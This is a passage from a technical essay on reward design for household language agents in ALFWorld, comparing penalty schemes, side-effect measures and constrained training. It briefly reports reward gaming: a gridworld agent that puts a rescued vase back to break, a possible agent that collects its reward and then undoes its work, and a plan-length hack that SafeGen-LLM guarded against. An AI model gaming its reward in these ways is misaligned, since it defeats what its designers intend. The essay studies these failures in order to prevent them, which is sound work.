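GiGPO makes the threshold unusually sharp. Suppose eight successful attempts all pass through the state with the open drawer and differ only in that one closes it. With a penalty of 0.3, the comparison between whole attempts, which excludes the discount, gives closing an advantage of +2.65. The comparison between steps, which includes the discount, gives closing −2.65, so the two cancel exactly with Feng and colleagues' weights. With a penalty of 0.6, both advantages are positive and total +5.29. Raising the penalty further would not change the advantages in this group,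 because GiGPO divides by the standard deviation.

A large penalty causes the opposite failure. If an agent expects to leave 12 drawers open while searching the living room, at a penalty of 1 point each, success scores at most −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get for doing nothing. The agent could avoid the penalty by closing the drawers, but a model that almost never closes anything has almost no examples to learn from.

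Even a modest penalty can have this effect early in training if failed attempts pay it too. Ignoring the discount, an agent that succeeds with probability $p$ and leaves $n$ receptacles open on average does better by searching than by doing nothing only if

$$10p > cn.$$

With prompting alone, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeds in 14.8% of games, so the left side is 1.48. If it leaves three receptacles open on average, a penalty of 0.6 per receptacle makes the right side 1.8. At that success rate, about 28% of groups of eight would contain no success if every game were equally hard. With the penalty, those groups train the model to open fewer receptacles, and dividing by the standard deviation makes their training signal as strong as that from groups with successes.

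A designer can prevent this by penalizing only successful attempts and capping the total penalty at, say, 5 points. The messiest success then still scores higher than any failure. But with a penalty of 0.6 per open receptacle, the tenth and any after it would add nothing to the total.

### Penalties for lost options

The designs so far require someone to decide which changes count. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, argue that listing every possible disruption won't scale to complex environments. They penalize an agent for making other states harder to reach. At each step, the agent's reward is the task reward minus $\beta\, d(s; s')$, where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and

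$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{S}}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big).$$

The sum runs over the set $\mathcal{S}$ of all possible states. $R(s;x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and otherwise shrinks by a constant factor for each step needed. Slicing the only tomato makes every state with a whole tomato unreachable, so the penalty is large.

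Some tasks need irreversible changes. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette, but it can cross a room without breaking a vase. Krakovna and colleagues penalize both changes. They rely on the reward for the omelette to outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, and on the penalty for breaking the vase to outweigh the benefit of saving a few steps. This works only if someone can find a value of $\beta$ that separates the two cases.

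Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a related method called attainable utility preservation. They give the agent several auxiliary reward functions and penalize actions that change how much of each it could still collect:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most auxiliary reward $i$ the agent could collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for a step, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary rewards can be random. In a small grid with a crate, five random rewards were enough to keep the agent from pushing the crate into a corner. The full version of the method gave the best outcome in all five test grids.

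This penalty can also make inaction score higher than finishing the task. An agent can't collect any auxiliary reward once the episode is over, so ending the episode incurs the full penalty of $\lambda$. Reaching a goal worth 1 point therefore earns $1-\lambda$, and Turner and colleagues found that agents with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished the task that way. An ALFWorld game also ends at success, so with a success reward of 10, the same would happen when $\lambda$ is above 10.

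Neither method deals well with open drawers. If reachability doesn't depend on the number of steps, there is no penalty for leaving a drawer open, because the agent can always close it again. If reachability shrinks by 1% per step, the penalty for an open drawer that the agent can close with one command is at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, far less than the penalty for slicing a tomato. This version would also penalize walking across the room, because that puts some states a step farther away.

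The choice of baseline matters too. Krakovna and colleagues tested three, and the two simpler ones led to strange behavior:

| Baseline | Failure in their gridworlds | Effect on a searched drawer |
|---|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it | Closing the drawer stops the penalty |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent saves a vase from falling off the belt, collects the reward and puts it back to break | Closing the drawer stops the penalty |
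| The state if the agent had done nothing for this one step | Neither of these | The agent pays for opening the drawer and gets nothing back for closing it |

The third baseline removes the agent's reason to put the vase back, but also its reason to close the drawer. Attainable utility preservation uses this baseline and penalizes changes in both directions, so it could even penalize the agent for closing the drawer. In ALFWorld, nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so the starting state is a better baseline. In a real home, an agent with the starting-state baseline might close a cabinet that someone else had just opened.

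Both papers used simple learning programs in tiny grids. Krakovna and colleagues say their exact measure is impractical in anything more complex, because it compares every pair of states. In the living room with 21 drawers and a cabinet, counting only whether each is open or closed already gives about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ pairs of states.

### A separate cost with a limit

Instead of choosing a penalty, a designer can choose how much mess is acceptable. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, set out the standard form of this idea for language agents:

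$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le H.$$

The agent maximizes its expected reward $R$ while keeping its expected cost $C$ below a limit $H$. A common way to train such an agent is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost, raising the penalty while the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. If the cost were the number of drawers left open, the penalty would rise until it passed 0.5, the point above which closing them immediately becomes worthwhile for the agent, so the designer would not have to work out that threshold.

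The limit applies to the average across games, so an agent allowed half an open drawer per game could leave five open in one game out of ten and none in the rest. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, notes that methods with an adjustable penalty kept unsafe behavior within limits fairly consistently in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, but cannot guarantee that any single attempt is safe. *VLSA* (2025) objects that such training doesn't enforce limits while the robot is working, and adds a separate layer that does. An agent can also always satisfy the limit by doing nothing. If it can't yet search without leaving drawers open, the penalty may rise until searching earns less reward than doing nothing.

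Researchers have begun to apply cost limits to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. SafeVLA maximizes task return while keeping each safety cost within a limit, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). *SafeDojo* (2026) adds safety costs to a task reward of 0 or 1 and trains the robot on imagined attempts to avoid risky practice in the real world.

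### Scoring the room after success

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) show in *Arrive and Survive* that an agent can still fail after reaching its goal. They trained simulated robots to reach a target without falling or entering a hazard. Each episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and continues after the robot arrives, but a failure ends it immediately. With an existing method, some robots reached the target and then immediately fell over or ran into something.

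That method learns from the places a robot later reached, and it gives a future cut short by a fall as much total weight as a long one. Li and colleagues weight each future by $1-0.99^{L}$, where $L$ is the number of steps before failure. A robot that falls after 10 steps gets a weight of 0.10, and one that lasts 500 steps gets 0.99. They also train a small network to predict survival, and most of the gain comes from using its estimate when improving the robot's choice of actions. The only safety information they use is a single bit recording whether the robot has failed.

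In one task, a four-legged robot's average time at the target rose from 277 to 684 steps, and in another a humanoid's rose from 22 to 266. These results are from simulated robot control, not language models. The method also learns only from failures that end the episode, so it would get no signal from a drawer left open.

Scoring what happens after the goal is reached would still help in ALFWorld. Suppose a game ran for ten more steps after the goal predicate first became true, then gave 10 points minus any penalties if the goal still held. The reward would come at the same time whether the agent tidied or waited, so any positive penalty would make tidying worthwhile. In ten steps, the agent could close the destination drawer and go back to close about four others. The goal has to hold at the end because otherwise the agent could collect the reward and then undo its work, as the agent that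 put the vase back did. The main drawback is computing time, since well-trained agents finish a game in about ten steps and ten more would double its length.

### Results from training with safety requirements

Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) report the clearest figures for household planners in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*. Their method, Safe-Align, trains a model to prefer the safe plan in pairs of safe and unsafe plans for the same chore, with most of the weight on the actions after the two plans diverge. Like Plaut's training, it involves no trial and error. They tested it in VirtualHome, a household simulator, using a program that checks for hazards both during a plan and in the final state.

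The table compares models trained only on household plans with models that also had Safe-Align. The last two columns show the success rate multiplied by the share of successful plans that were safe.

| Model | Success, before | Success, after | Safe success, before | Safe success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 69.9% | 69.4% | 65.8% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.4% | 72.9% | 67.8% | 69.8% |
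| Mistral-7B | 75.4% | 68.8% | 65.3% | 66.8% |

The success rates of the two Llama models each fell by half a percentage point, while Mistral's fell by 6.5 points. But Mistral completed slightly more tasks safely than before, so its net loss was in unsafe successes. The percentages fit a test set of 199 tasks. If that is the size, Mistral safely completed only three more tasks, too few to rule out chance. Huang and colleagues also found that hazards in the final state, such as a stove left on, were much more common than hazards during the task.

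Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, come closest to reinforcement learning on ALFWorld with a safety requirement. They use a simplified version in which the model sees the complete state and writes its whole plan at once. A verifier sorts the plans, and GRPO trains on these rewards:

| Plan | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable | −1 |
| Contains an impossible action | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| Breaks a safety constraint | −0.6 to −0.4 |
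| Safe but misses the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Safe and reaches the goal | 1 |

Within each range, plans that get closer to the goal earn more. The formula is designed to score a safe plan above an unsafe one, even if only the unsafe one reaches the goal. A safe plan that makes no progress earns −0.2, while a plan that reaches the goal but breaks a constraint earns at most −0.4.

Xu and colleagues report that GRPO raised success on this version of ALFWorld beyond what imitation had achieved. However, the constraint they give as an example requires the agent to put the laptop on the table before the clock. That constraint tests whether a model can follow an extra rule, but breaking it would not leave the room any messier.

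The more detailed results come from four planning domains, such as stacking blocks and tightening nuts. When a four-billion-parameter model imitated plans made without constraints, 80% of its plans that reached the goal broke a constraint. When it imitated plans in which the constraint had changed the solution, 0.8% did. GRPO then raised success from 59% to 70.5%, but safety violations stayed at 0.5% of all plans. The training examples had already prevented nearly all violations, which left little room for the reward to improve safety. They had also made success common enough that GRPO did not push the model toward harmless failure, which stayed at 1.5%.

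The reward had more room to reduce violations in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026). That study used similar domains and ranked safety violations even lower, below impossible actions. During GRPO, average violations fell from 4% to 0.5% of plans for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 6.5% to 2% for an eight-billion-parameter one, while success rose by 8.5 and 13.5 points. The researchers did not train a comparison model on the goal alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the safety ranking.

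They also had to guard against a new kind of reward hacking. Their reward gives partial credit based on the number of steps a plan completes before its first violation. If they had divided this number by the length of the model's own plan, the model could have raised its score by writing shorter plans, so they divided by the length of a reference solution.

Penalties can make agents safer but less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could grant favors that harmed an absent team. Penalizing this harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of the favors designed as traps, but also reduced the share of all favors granted from 77.5% to 70.5%.

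*HomeGuard* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to train a separate model that identifies risks in household scenes. The acting agent's reward could then stay as simple as before, but it would still not train the agent to be careful.

### Deciding what belongs on the list

Most of these designs depend on someone predicting what could go wrong, and Huang and colleagues found that people are not very good at this. Their agents sometimes left the refrigerator open after taking out food, a hazard people would overlook because they would assume the agent closes the door. They therefore began their list by watching what agents did in two simulators, then extended it to 2,027 tasks using language models in roles such as firefighter and parent. Starting from observed behavior is sensible for ALFWorld too, since logs of finished games already contain the common kinds of mess.

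Chua and colleagues try to learn the constraints from examples of good and bad behavior. In a small text-based navigation game, they report fewer violations when danger zones moved. This avoids writing the rules by hand, but someone still has to recognize the bad examples.

Describing commands instead of tasks also helps. In the office and shop environments built by Kovalenko and Redchych, every tool comes with a declaration of which data it reads and writes and whether its effects are reversible, and a program uses these declarations to check any task. ALFWorld has only about a dozen commands, so writing similar declarations would take very little work. A program could then list everything an agent had changed in any game, without a separate checklist for each one. The declarations can't be used to determine whether the user minds an open drawer or a moved bottle.

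Nor can any of these rewards, even a penalty for lost options, cover what the simulator leaves out, such as a microwave left running.
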